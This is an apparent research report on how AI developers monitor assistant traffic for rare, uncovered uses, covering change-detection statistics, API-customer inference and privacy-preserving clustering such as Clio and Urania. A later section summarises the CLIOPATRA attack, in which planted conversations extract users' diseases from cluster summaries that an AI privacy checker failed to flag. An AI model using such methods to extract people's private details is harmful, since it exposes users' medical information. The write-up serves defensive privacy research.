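Fifty countries can form about 10^15 subsets, but the software needs to check only 50 of them. If a group's counts are q times their expected values, each country i, with actual count cᵢ and expected count bᵢ, adds cᵢ ln q − bᵢ(q − 1) to the score. This is positive only when cᵢ/bᵢ exceeds (q − 1)/ln q, so the best subset always consists of the countries with the highest ratios of actual to expected counts. The software can therefore sort the countries by this ratio and check the top one, the top two, and so on. With several attributes, it can optimise one at a time, though it may then miss the best combination.

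A large search will turn up a high score by chance even if nothing has changed. To correct for this, the developer can simulate 999 weeks from the expected counts, run the whole search on each, and see how often the highest simulated score is at least as high as the real one.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a few patients with a new illness turn up at hospitals in one district. *Semantic Scan* (2016) searches free text for such patterns. It learns topics that are more common in recent text than in older text, assigns each new document to a topic, then looks for neighbouring places with more documents on a topic than expected. The paper tests the method on emergency department complaints from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and on Yelp reviews, where the aim was to find new business trends. It reports earlier and more accurate detection than with three other topic-modelling methods.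 Maurya (2015), in *Spatial Semantic Scan*, searches for the topic and the places together, alternating between the two until they fit.

An assistant's developer would have to group use by something other than neighbourhood, such as account or app. Clio, for example, does not support analysis by geography. Farm workers spread thinly over hundreds of apps would be harder to find than patients at neighbouring hospitals.

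### Rare-category discovery

Rare-category discovery methods are designed to show a person at least one example of every category while having them read as few inputs as possible. These methods typically search for small spots where inputs are packed much more tightly than those around them, since a new use often produces many similar questions. A person reads one input from the most suspicious spot and names its category. The software then sets aside the inputs around it and moves to the next spot.

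In a typical week, the developer had 140,000 conversations that its classifier could not place with confidence, and 1 in 2,800 came from farm workers. If it read these conversations at random, it would need to read 8,400 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one from a farm worker. If it instead read one conversation from each suspicious spot, starting with the most suspicious, and the farm workers' questions formed the 200th, it would need to read 200. Once it has one example, the developer can search for others with similar embeddings and use them to train a classifier.

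The method works only if the group's conversations lie close together in the embedding space, and ten conversations scattered over different subjects would not. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the embedding model and k-means can group rare topics badly, so the developer should search the embeddings directly as well as the finished clusters.

### Watching 10,000 clusters at once

If the developer divides a million daily conversations into 10,000 clusters, each gets 100 a day on average, and the daily count in a cluster of that size has a standard deviation of about 10. Ten additional conversations from farm workers would raise that count by one standard deviation, but they would be obvious in a cluster of their own. Updating 10,000 CUSUM sums a day costs almost nothing. Clustering all the traffic would cost about $490 a day at the prices Tamkin and colleagues gave for 2024, and reading the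 alarms could easily cost more.

Checking 10,000 unchanged clusters daily for increases of more than three standard deviations would give about 13 false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction would raise the limit to about 4.4 standard deviations, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm on a given day. Evidence of a steady rise would then have to build up for about twice as long to reach the limit.

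Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a monitor that runs indefinitely can fail to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. If nothing has changed but the monitor eventually raises an alarm, and the developer stops to look at the first one, every alarm up to then is false. They therefore limit the false discovery rate relative to how long the monitoring lasts. A developer that allows a false discovery rate of q over an expected H steps sets this limit, α, to q/H.

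Their method keeps a running score for each stream of data:

M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1)L_t,

where L_t is how much more likely the latest observation is if the stream has changed. With K streams, it sorts the scores from highest to lowest and finds the largest r for which the r-th score is at least K/(αr). It then reports the top r streams. The division by r means that strong evidence in several streams lowers the bar for all of them.

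Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams for 400 steps with q = 0.05. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 10 or 50 streams rose by half a standard deviation. The table gives the chance of any alarm when nothing had changed, and the average number of steps needed to report 80 per cent of the changed streams.

| Method | False alarm | Delay with 10 changed | Delay with 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
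| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Their method | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni version | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |

The uncorrected method was fast but useless, because it gave a false alarm in nearly every run. SHEREF, from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025), is faster than Dandapanthula and Ramdas's method, but its guarantee applies at a time fixed in advance, not at the first alarm, when a developer would normally act. Unlike their method, which assumes a fixed set of streams, SHEREF allows streams to join and leave. That would suit clusters, which appear and disappear from week to week.

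The correction lengthens the delay less than the number of clusters suggests, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Over a year, with q = 0.05, the threshold is 7,300 for one cluster and 73 million for 10,000 clusters. By the formula from Halme and Koivunen, the higher threshold increases the delay from about 18 days to 36 if a cluster rises by one standard deviation, and from two days to four if it rises by three. Watching 10,000 clusters is therefore practical if a new use forms its own cluster, but detection is slow if the new use only makes an existing cluster slightly larger.

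The developer might also lack the budget to check every cluster each day with its best classifier. If it can check 200 a day, a simple rotation takes 50 days. Halme and Koivunen describe a better rule, in which the monitor stays with a stream until its CUSUM returns to zero or raises an alarm, then moves to the next. Researchers have proved that versions of this rule are close to optimal when the monitor can sample one stream at a time and false alarms must be rare. When there are many more streams than the monitor can sample, adding a small amount to every unwatched stream's score at each step helps keep the monitor from spending too long on one.

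If the developer only needs to know that something has changed, it can combine evidence from all the clusters. But for a group as small as the farm workers, summing 10,000 scores mostly adds noise. One method that Halme and Koivunen review assumes that each stream has a small probability p of being affected and sums log(1 − p + p·e^ℓ) across streams, where ℓ is the stream's evidence. With p = 0.1, evidence of 1 shrinks to 0.16, while evidence of 10 shrinks only to 7.7. In their simulation of 100 streams, this and two similar methods detected the change fastest when only one stream had changed, but lost their advantage as more streams changed.

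### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known public figures on rare groups of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond, and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It then estimated how common such conversations were in ChatGPT's traffic.

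| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two user figures at 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

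OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and says they "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It also says catching a useful share of such conversations means accepting some false positives. But it published no margins of error, sample sizes or classifier error rates with the figures, and these matter a great deal when rates are so low. If the true share of messages were 0.01 per cent, a classifier that caught every such message and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of the rest would report double the true figure. Errors also accumulate over a week. For someone who sends 25 messages, a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent per message gives a 0.025 per cent chance of at least one false flag, over a third of the reported rate for psychosis and mania.

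Missed cases are just as hard to rule out. If clinicians read 30,000 unflagged messages and found no signs of psychosis or mania, the rate among unflagged messages could still be 0.01 per cent, as high as OpenAI's whole estimate. The figures are good evidence that these groups are large in absolute terms, but it is hard to tell from them whether the groups are growing, and OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable.

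Outsiders have few ways to check. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the lack of public knowledge largely on the companies' secrecy. The article cites a panel of over 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1 per cent had asked generative AI for mental health advice. That is far above OpenAI's rates, but people who ask for advice are not necessarily in a crisis.

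OpenAI responded by changing the model and its tests. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that after an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, the share of replies without disallowed content rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent on emotional reliance and from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent on mental health. Both tests belong to OpenAI's deliberately difficult Production Benchmarks, so the low early scores do not mean that most replies in real conversations contained disallowed content.

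It estimates that, in real traffic, replies falling short of its guidelines became 65 per cent less common in conversations about mental health and in those about suicide or self-harm, and about 80 per cent less common in those about emotional reliance. These estimates depend on what counts as a bad reply, and clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

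The two new tests stayed in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card addendum* for GPT-5.1 lists them among the standard checks before a model's release. More recently, OpenAI consulted over 80 licensed experts on another evaluation. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, it covers everyday conversations about stress and relationships as well as crises.

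## Working out what an API customer has built

The methods described so far work best when the developer knows what a conversation is for. It usually knows this on its own website, because it designed the page and can follow a user from one message to the next. API customers send requests from their own software, so the developer sees the text of each request but not the finished product, the people who use it or what happens to the reply. A request to extract the quantities from a note could come from a recipe app or a hospital pharmacy, and the reply could go to someone who checks it or straight into an ordering system.

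Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company saw agents order financial trades through its API but could not tell whether the trades went through. The company also believed that many apparent data thefts were only tests.

### Signals in the requests

The developer can still learn a good deal from what it receives. One of the best signals is the system prompt, the standing instructions an app sends with each user's message.

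| Signal | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The product's role | Who uses the product |
| Repeated template | Which requests come from the same feature | How varied its users are |
| Tool definitions | What actions the product can take | Whether the actions are real or part of a test |
| Attached files | The trade or field of work | Whether the user understands the file |
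| Languages | What users read and write | Which country they are in |
| Hours of use | Whether people or scheduled software send the requests | Local time, unless the country is known |
| Volume | The scale of use, and sudden launches | The number of users |
| Declared use at sign-up | What the customer planned | Whether the plan has changed |

Before analysing the requests, the developer should separate the text an app sends every time from the text that changes. Otherwise a long system prompt, like a long document, can dominate the embedding and obscure a short question. To separate the two, the developer can group requests by API key, find the passages that most requests in each group share, and treat the rest as the end user's part.

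The hours when an API customer's traffic arrives can help show what the customer has built. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, found that recipe requests in its chat products were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. local time as on average (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use rose at weekends in both chat and API traffic, though from a lower base in the API. Traffic that stays level through nights and weekends probably comes from scheduled software.

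### Two readings of the pesticide app

Suppose an analyst looks at the account behind the farm workers' app. The details are again invented. The billing address is in Lisbon, and the company gave its use case as "customer messaging" when it signed up. The system prompt contains only an instruction to give short, polite answers. Users write in Portuguese and attach photos of pesticide labels. Most conversations start around 09:00 UTC, which is 10 a.m. in Lisbon in summer.

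The analyst wrongly concludes that a farm-supply shop has built a tool for its sales staff. This conclusion fits every signal, and it is reassuring because trained staff with the label in front of them would catch many wrong answers. But the spelling and the product registrations on the labels are Brazilian, and 09:00 UTC is 6 a.m. in São Paulo, when farm workers are getting ready to spray.

The same timestamps can lead an analyst to different conclusions about who the users are, depending on the time zone. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking that shop staff are three times as likely as farm workers, then finds a cluster of conversations at a time that is 6 a.m. in Brazil and 10 a.m. in Portugal. If the users are in Brazil, the probability of this cluster might be 60 per cent for farm workers and 5 per cent for shop staff. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of farm workers then rise from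 1:3 to 4:1, or 80 per cent. If the users are in Portugal, the probability of the cluster might be 20 per cent for farm workers and 50 per cent for shop staff, and the chance that they are farm workers falls from 25 to 12 per cent. The probabilities in this example are guesses.

What users write may be better evidence. Someone who says "my tank holds 20 litres" or asks about stinging eyes is probably doing the spraying. Asking the app company would be quicker still. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before testing the assistant on pesticide questions, because those questions fall outside the covered conditions either way.

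### Why the customer is the better unit

A single API customer can change the traffic mix in a day. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day from 8,000 customers of equal size, and 10 per cent concern spreadsheets. A large retailer then joins and sends 250,000 requests a day for product descriptions. The spreadsheet share drops to 8 per cent, although the other customers have changed nothing. A monitor that compares requests would raise an alarm, and the developer might try to explain a decline in spreadsheet use that hasn't happened.

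One way to measure this dependence is the effective number of customers,

N_eff = 1/Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is customer i's share of traffic. It gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same concentration. With the retailer at 20 per cent and each of the others at 0.01 per cent, N_eff is about 25, even though the developer has 8,001 customers. The developer can also recalculate every category's share with one customer left out at a time. Leaving out the retailer returns spreadsheets to 10 per cent, which identifies the cause.

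*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 300 models from many companies. Programming had often made up over 80 per cent of the tokens that went through xAI's models, but in late November 2025 the mix suddenly broadened to include more roleplay, technology and academic use. The change coincided with the free release of an xAI model through some consumer apps, which probably brought in many non-programmers. A few distribution deals could therefore have changed who was using the model within weeks.

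The developer can also sample each customer's requests separately, not just those from new accounts. With 30 requests from each customer, it has a 96 per cent chance of seeing any given use that makes up a tenth of that customer's traffic (1 − 0.9^30), however small the customer is. It can then report the share of customers with uses the assessment didn't cover, as well as the share of requests that fall outside it.

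Grouping use by customer is still too coarse for some purposes. A tutoring app may send the same system prompt for a ten-year-old and a nursing student, but only the nursing student's questions could lead to a patient getting the wrong dose. The developer can look at the part of each request that changes, or ask the app company to attach a scrambled identifier for each end user. It should also track each API key separately, since one company may build several products under one account.

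### Counting tasks in API traffic

Studies of API traffic can show which tasks are common, but they are much less reliable for counting the people or products involved. For the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February on Claude.ai and its first-party API, the service it sells directly to other developers. The ten most common tasks made up 33 per cent of API traffic, up from 28 per cent in August 2025. Most of that rise had happened by November, when the share was 32 per cent (Anthropic, 2026).

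Two kinds of API work had at least doubled their share since November. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. The other was automated trading and market monitoring. A developer that had never tested its model on trading would want to know about the growth in trading. But a doubled share could come from hundreds of firms or from one large one, and the developer would respond differently in each case.

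Software design can also distort the counts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as separate tasks. Coding grew as a share of API traffic, but overall concentration stayed roughly flat because the coding was spread over many task categories. Anthropic could explain this because it built the product. If an outside customer had redesigned its agent this way, Anthropic might have thought the customer had taken on new kinds of work.

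Conversation length also depends on the product. In the June edition, Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session with the same kind of output had one human prompt. The office assistant's limit on task length therefore has to count tool calls as well as messages.

### Actions without their setting

In a study of agents, Anthropic examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its API. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, for instance to run code or send an email. Claude read each call with its system prompt and conversation history, and judged how risky it was and how independently the agent was acting. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. About 80 per cent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved, and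 only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

These figures describe tool calls, and Anthropic could not reliably link calls into sessions. Agents that make many calls per task therefore count for more. If a coding agent makes 100 calls per task and a customer-service agent makes two, and each accounts for half of all calls, coding is only 2 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs that product, so the researchers could measure how long the agent worked there before stopping and how often users interrupted it.

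The 73 per cent figure could also be too high or too low. In manual checks, Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. But Anthropic also says that customers may have people review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot observe them, so the true figure could be higher than 73 per cent.

The riskier actions are just as hard to identify. One cluster involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. From the calls alone, this could be a robot at work or a simulation. Like Clio's research runs, the study leaves out clusters with too few customers, so it would miss the pesticide app.

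### Traffic through a router

The OpenRouter study covers models from more companies than Anthropic's study does, but has less detail about each request. Aubakirova and colleagues had metadata on billions of requests, such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the text. To identify subject matter, they relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced for about 0.25 per cent of prompts and replies. These came only from customers who had agreed to this in return for lower prices, so the sample may not represent those who value privacy most.

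The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. At roughly four characters to a token, that is about 250 tokens, or 4 per cent of the average prompt of just over 6,000 tokens. If an app puts a long system prompt first, the classifier may label the instructions without reading the user's question. Its categories can also be misleading. About 80 per cent of the tokens under "science" concerned machine learning and AI, so growth in that category would be little evidence of increased use for chemistry.

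Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming rose from about 11 per cent of tokens in early 2025 to over 50 per cent late in the year. The starting figure is a little puzzling, since consistent labels were available only from May. Programming prompts often have over 20,000 tokens. If the average programming prompt had 20,000 tokens and the average prompt overall had 6,000, half of all tokens would come from only 15 per cent of requests.

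Programming and technology made up more than 80 per cent of tokens sent through Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, while software engineering made up nearly half of tool calls on Anthropic's own API. This gap is not evidence of drift, because it could reflect differences in the studies' customers, categories, dates or units (tokens versus tool calls).

OpenRouter's location data come from billing records, which would place the farm workers in Lisbon.

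### Traffic the developer cannot see

Some arrangements remove even these signals. The table gives typical cases, though contracts differ.

| Arrangement | What the developer may see | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Requests, replies and account details | The app company |
| Reseller or router | Requests under the reseller's account | The reseller knows the customer, and the app company knows the users |
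| Another company's cloud | Total usage or sales, depending on the contract | The cloud company and the app company |
| Zero data retention | Requests while the system processes them, then billing records | The app company, if it keeps logs |
| Open weights | Downloads, at most | Whoever runs the model |

It is much harder to examine use customer by customer when customers buy access through a router. If the pesticide app did this, its ten conversations a day would arrive mixed with those of thousands of other apps, and a check on newly opened accounts would miss it. The developer could ask the router to label each customer's requests with a separate code, which would let the developer tell customers apart without learning their names.

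Use can also appear to change when a customer starts accessing the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic defines its first-party API traffic as traffic that comes directly through Anthropic. If the invented retailer switched from the developer's API to a cloud company, direct traffic would fall by a fifth and spreadsheets would again make up 10 per cent of what remained, even though the retailer would still be generating the same product descriptions with the same model.

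Under zero data retention, the developer agrees not to store a customer's requests after answering them. If the contract allows, it may still be able to classify each request as it arrives and keep only the totals. But if it later adds a category, such as pesticides, it cannot count the earlier requests that belonged in it.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, receive no requests from users who run the models themselves. A router can supply some of the missing data. On OpenRouter, about 52 per cent of the tokens processed by open-weight models were for roleplay, which would be an important warning to a developer whose safety assessment assumed office work. But this figure is little evidence of how people use models on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models were losing share on OpenRouter, but noted that people often host such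 models themselves, so total use could have grown.

### Getting the evidence from customers

A developer that can't see the traffic has to get evidence from someone who can. The easiest way is attestation, in which the customer declares what its product does and who uses it. But the customer holds the evidence, and it has a reason to describe its use as covered if the alternative is extra checks or losing the service. Declarations also go out of date, as the pesticide app's did when farm workers started using it.

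Suppose 80 of the developer's 8,000 customers have an uncovered use, and half of them say so. The other 40 are among the 7,960 customers who declared that all their uses are covered. If the developer audits 100 of these customers at random, it has only a 40 per cent chance of finding even one of them. It would do better to start with customers whose declarations do not match their tools, languages or hours of use.

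A reporting duty requires the customer to provide regular figures, such as the number of conversations in each language, the number of users under 18 and any injuries. Often only the customer can supply them. Each report should state how many conversations the customer checked, because a report of no problems is worthless if the customer checked none.

The deployer, here the app company, can learn more from monitoring because it can follow a user over time and find out whether an answer caused harm. But it may never have read the safety assessment, and a firm with three employees is unlikely to build its own classifiers. The developer could give the company the conditions the assessment covered in measurable form, along with software that runs on the company's servers and sends back only counts.

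In a sample audit, an outside auditor reads some of the conversations, and the strength of the result depends on who chooses them. Even under zero data retention, the developer may have a list of request numbers from its billing records. It can draw 300 at random and ask the app company to give the matching conversations to the auditor. If the auditor finds none outside the covered conditions, the share of such conversations is probably below 1 per cent. If the app company cannot produce 15 of the 300, the share could be 5 per cent or more, because the missing conversations may all be outside the covered conditions. If the app company picks the 300 itself, the audit gives no upper bound on that share.

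Interviews can reveal things that don't show up in traffic. According to HeadTopics (2026), a Japanese news site, Anthropic spent two months interviewing 58 customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, and sorted 140 pieces of software by purpose and by the builder's job. Interviews like these help explain what people make, but they are a poor way to find a rare use. A random sample of 58 of the invented developer's 8,000 customers would have a 0.7 per cent chance of including the one behind the pesticide app.

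All of these methods are hardest to apply to open-weight models. A licence can require anyone who runs such a model to report how they use it, but the developer has no list of these users to sample for audits.

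## Measuring under privacy limits

A member of the invented developer's safety team confirmed the pesticide cluster by reading 30 conversations. Many developers restrict this kind of reading, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and employers' secrets. Staff can instead work from summaries and counts that software produces from the conversations. To keep personal details out of these results, developers mainly either combine several imperfect filters, so that few details get past all of them, or add random noise in a way that gives a mathematical guarantee. Both methods make rare uses harder to find.

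### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of privacy filters in Clio, the Anthropic clustering system discussed earlier. First, a model summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit private details. The software then drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model names and describes each remaining cluster, again with instructions to omit private details. Finally, a model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5 and removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation.

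They tested these layers on 5,000 conversations, using a model to check for private information. It found some in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had made the unsafe examples by inserting invented details such as names and addresses. That second test therefore tells us less about how well the model detects details that identify someone only in combination.

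The minimum cluster size matters most for finding new uses. Anthropic does not publish its minimum, but suppose it is 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000. A use that makes up 1 in 5,000 conversations would appear 50 times on average, so it would have about an even chance of reaching the minimum. For a use that makes up 1 in 10,000, the chance would be less than 1 in 100,000. This assumes that all the conversations about a use fall in one cluster. If a fifth of them fall elsewhere, as the farm workers' did, the use would have to make up 1 in 4,000 conversations to have an even chance.

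Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish. A rare use can therefore be included in a broader cluster whose name does not mention it.

A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain only two or three from the farm workers. The developer could instead cluster five million, for about $2,400 at the 2024 prices, and expect to find 50. But a rule that each cluster must include a minimum number of accounts would still exclude these conversations, because the workers share one account.

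### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a published result. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, and let M be a method that uses randomness to produce a result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is negligible. If a report has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning bankruptcy without your conversation in the data, adding your conversation can raise that chance to at most 27 per cent. A reader therefore learns little about whether your conversation was included. A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a small allowance for results that break the e^ε limit.

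The developer can add noise to a count before publishing it, with a noise value of n having probability proportional to e^(−ε|n|). At ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4. If someone had decided in advance to count pesticide conversations and there were ten a day, the published count would be between 8 and 12 on 93 per cent of days.

Naming a category that nobody listed in advance is harder, because the name alone could reveal that somebody wrote about it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use a method that names a category only if its noisy count exceeds

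τ = ⌈(1/ε) ln{(e^ε + 2δ − 1)/[(e^ε + 1)δ]}⌉,

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. The formula assumes that each person counts once, in one category. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the fraction is about 46 million and its logarithm is 17.6, so τ is 18. The method would name a category with 18 users 27 per cent of the time, one with 19 users 73 per cent of the time, and one with 25 users almost always. If each person could count in five categories, τ would rise to 89.

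The farm workers have 70 conversations a week. If those came from 70 different people and the developer could tell them apart, the count would be well above a threshold of 18, and noise in the counts would not be the main obstacle.

### Google's Urania

Liu and colleagues, at Google, built Urania to do roughly what Clio does with a formal guarantee. It has five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and another turns the summary into an embedding.
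2. A noisy version of k-means chooses the cluster centres. The software assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but does not publish the assignments.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters below a threshold.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
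5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the description never receives a conversation, so the guarantee does not depend on a model following instructions to omit private details.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified, non-private copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows how many of the Clio copy's topics Urania kept. Total ε is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

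| Total ε | Topics kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 91% | – |
| 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | about 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | – |
| 5 | 8% | about 300 |

The setting that kept 72 per cent of topics provides very little formal protection, since one conversation could change the probability of a result by a factor of e^17, or about 24 million. The strictest setting lost almost all the topics, and the factor was still 148. The researchers attribute much of the loss to the noisy clustering, which produced fewer usable centres and placed some so badly that no conversations were assigned to them. They could not determine which topics had disappeared, which is what a safety team would most want to know.

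The keyword list removes detail as well. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private pipeline put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A large cluster of pesticide questions could pass every threshold and still get a vague name if the list contained no word for pesticides. One version of the list adds words from private conversations to cover new topics, but at a total ε of 14 it kept only 45 per cent of topics. The published prompt for the first step also instructs the model to ignore non-English conversations, although some got through.

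A language model preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both sets of descriptions averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes another private system, uses a test closer to a monitor's purpose, in which an AI agent answers the same questions using only what each system published.

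Google has since applied Urania to real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) studies requests to generate or edit images with Nano Banana, Google's image tool, without letting the researchers view individual images or conversations. This method suits broad trends much better than rare uses.

### The cost of reporting every week

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to single conversations rather than to people. If a developer publishes 52 weekly reports with ε = 1, and each conversation appears in only one of them, the ε for each conversation is still 1. But someone who uses the assistant every week contributes to all 52 reports, and by the simplest rule for adding up privacy losses, that person's ε is 52.

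To keep each person's total at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ over the year, the developer could give each weekly report 1/52 of both. The threshold for naming a category would then rise from 18 users to 922. Quarterly reports would need a threshold of only 71 users and would each cover 13 times as many conversations, but a new use could go unreported for three months. Reporting frequency therefore matters much more here than the noise in any one count.

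The earlier method of matching clusters makes this worse because it processes last week's conversations again along with this week's. Each conversation therefore contributes to two reports, which doubles even the conversation-level ε.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes protecting privacy at the level of the user by combining each person's conversations and capping their total influence before adding noise. *CALLIOPE* (2026) describes it as an open challenge to distinguish new trends from noise in a continuing stream without using up the privacy budget. A developer that wants weekly alerts about new uses needs a solution to this problem.

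### Testing the layered protections

The filters avoid these drawbacks but have no formal guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider who adds conversations to the data could learn what someone else had told the assistant. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and targeted artificial medical conversations mixed with 1,000 public chats. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom.

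When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attacker confidently named a disease for 65 per cent of targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, it did so for 17 per cent of targets and was always right. A language model that guessed from the same facts, without Clio's output, was right for 22 per cent of targets but could not identify which of its guesses were correct.

The attack worked less often on larger datasets. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate with Claude models dropped from 26 per cent with 1,000 chats to 2 per cent with 100,000. The headline figure of 65 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to Claude's users, but even 2 per cent is serious when the attacker can be certain of someone's medical history.

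The result for the last layer, the automated privacy check, is more worrying. Across all the models, Annamalai and colleagues confidently extracted diseases from 163 cluster descriptions, and the check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, often because they contained no names or locations. A check that treats each detail separately can miss that the details together identify someone.

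Differential privacy gave better protection, even at very weak settings. Against Urania with ε = 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models. With ε = 50, between 58 and 100 per cent were right.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested for a more basic mistake by planting made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted conversations, they leaked at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and adding automatic redaction reduced the leaks to zero, but this result is less impressive because the redaction rules included patterns designed to match the planted strings. Clio does not quote conversations, so the leak rate does not apply to it.

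The minimum size also removed 22 of the 54 clusters, or 41 per cent. Those clusters held only about 7 per cent of the planted strings, which suggests they held a similarly small share of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore hide a large share of the different uses while removing little of the traffic.

### Anthropic's reply and audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the overall risk. Anthropic said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and limits on access to Clio. In August 2026, it published clusters from a research pilot it had run in the spring. Before publication, it gave a privacy group at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters. The group identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source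 project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

In its threat model, Anthropic treats planted conversations as possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know the sampling period in advance and the conversations would have to survive random sampling, the size minimums and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that neither the audit nor this reasoning rules out their attack. Outside researchers or people they know could learn a study's design beforehand, and malicious groups may already be able to send conversations in very large numbers. Annamalai and colleagues also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most likely one.

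Random sampling protects people, though neither side emphasises this. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, a particular person's conversation has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being included. A developer that analyses all its traffic to find rare uses gives up this protection. Raising the minimum size from 50 to 500 would also make rare uses harder to detect. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a use would need to make up 1 in 500 conversations, rather than 1 in 5,000, to have an even chance of appearing.

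### Three outside studies of Claude

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the spring pilot, in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups received the names, descriptions and sizes of the resulting clusters, along with tallies for questions with fixed answers, but never saw the conversations.

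Stanford studied how people work with Claude. Besides the earlier finding on consequential tasks, it reported that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. Oxford's early results link people's feelings to Claude's behaviour. For instance, people pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary results on Claude Code suggest that newer models save programmers more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study.

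Fixed usage categories could not have answered these questions. The researchers were much less able to check the answers, because nobody could compare a suspicious cluster with the conversations behind it. Anthropic's own staff usually refine such questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, since every new set of results needed a privacy review. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

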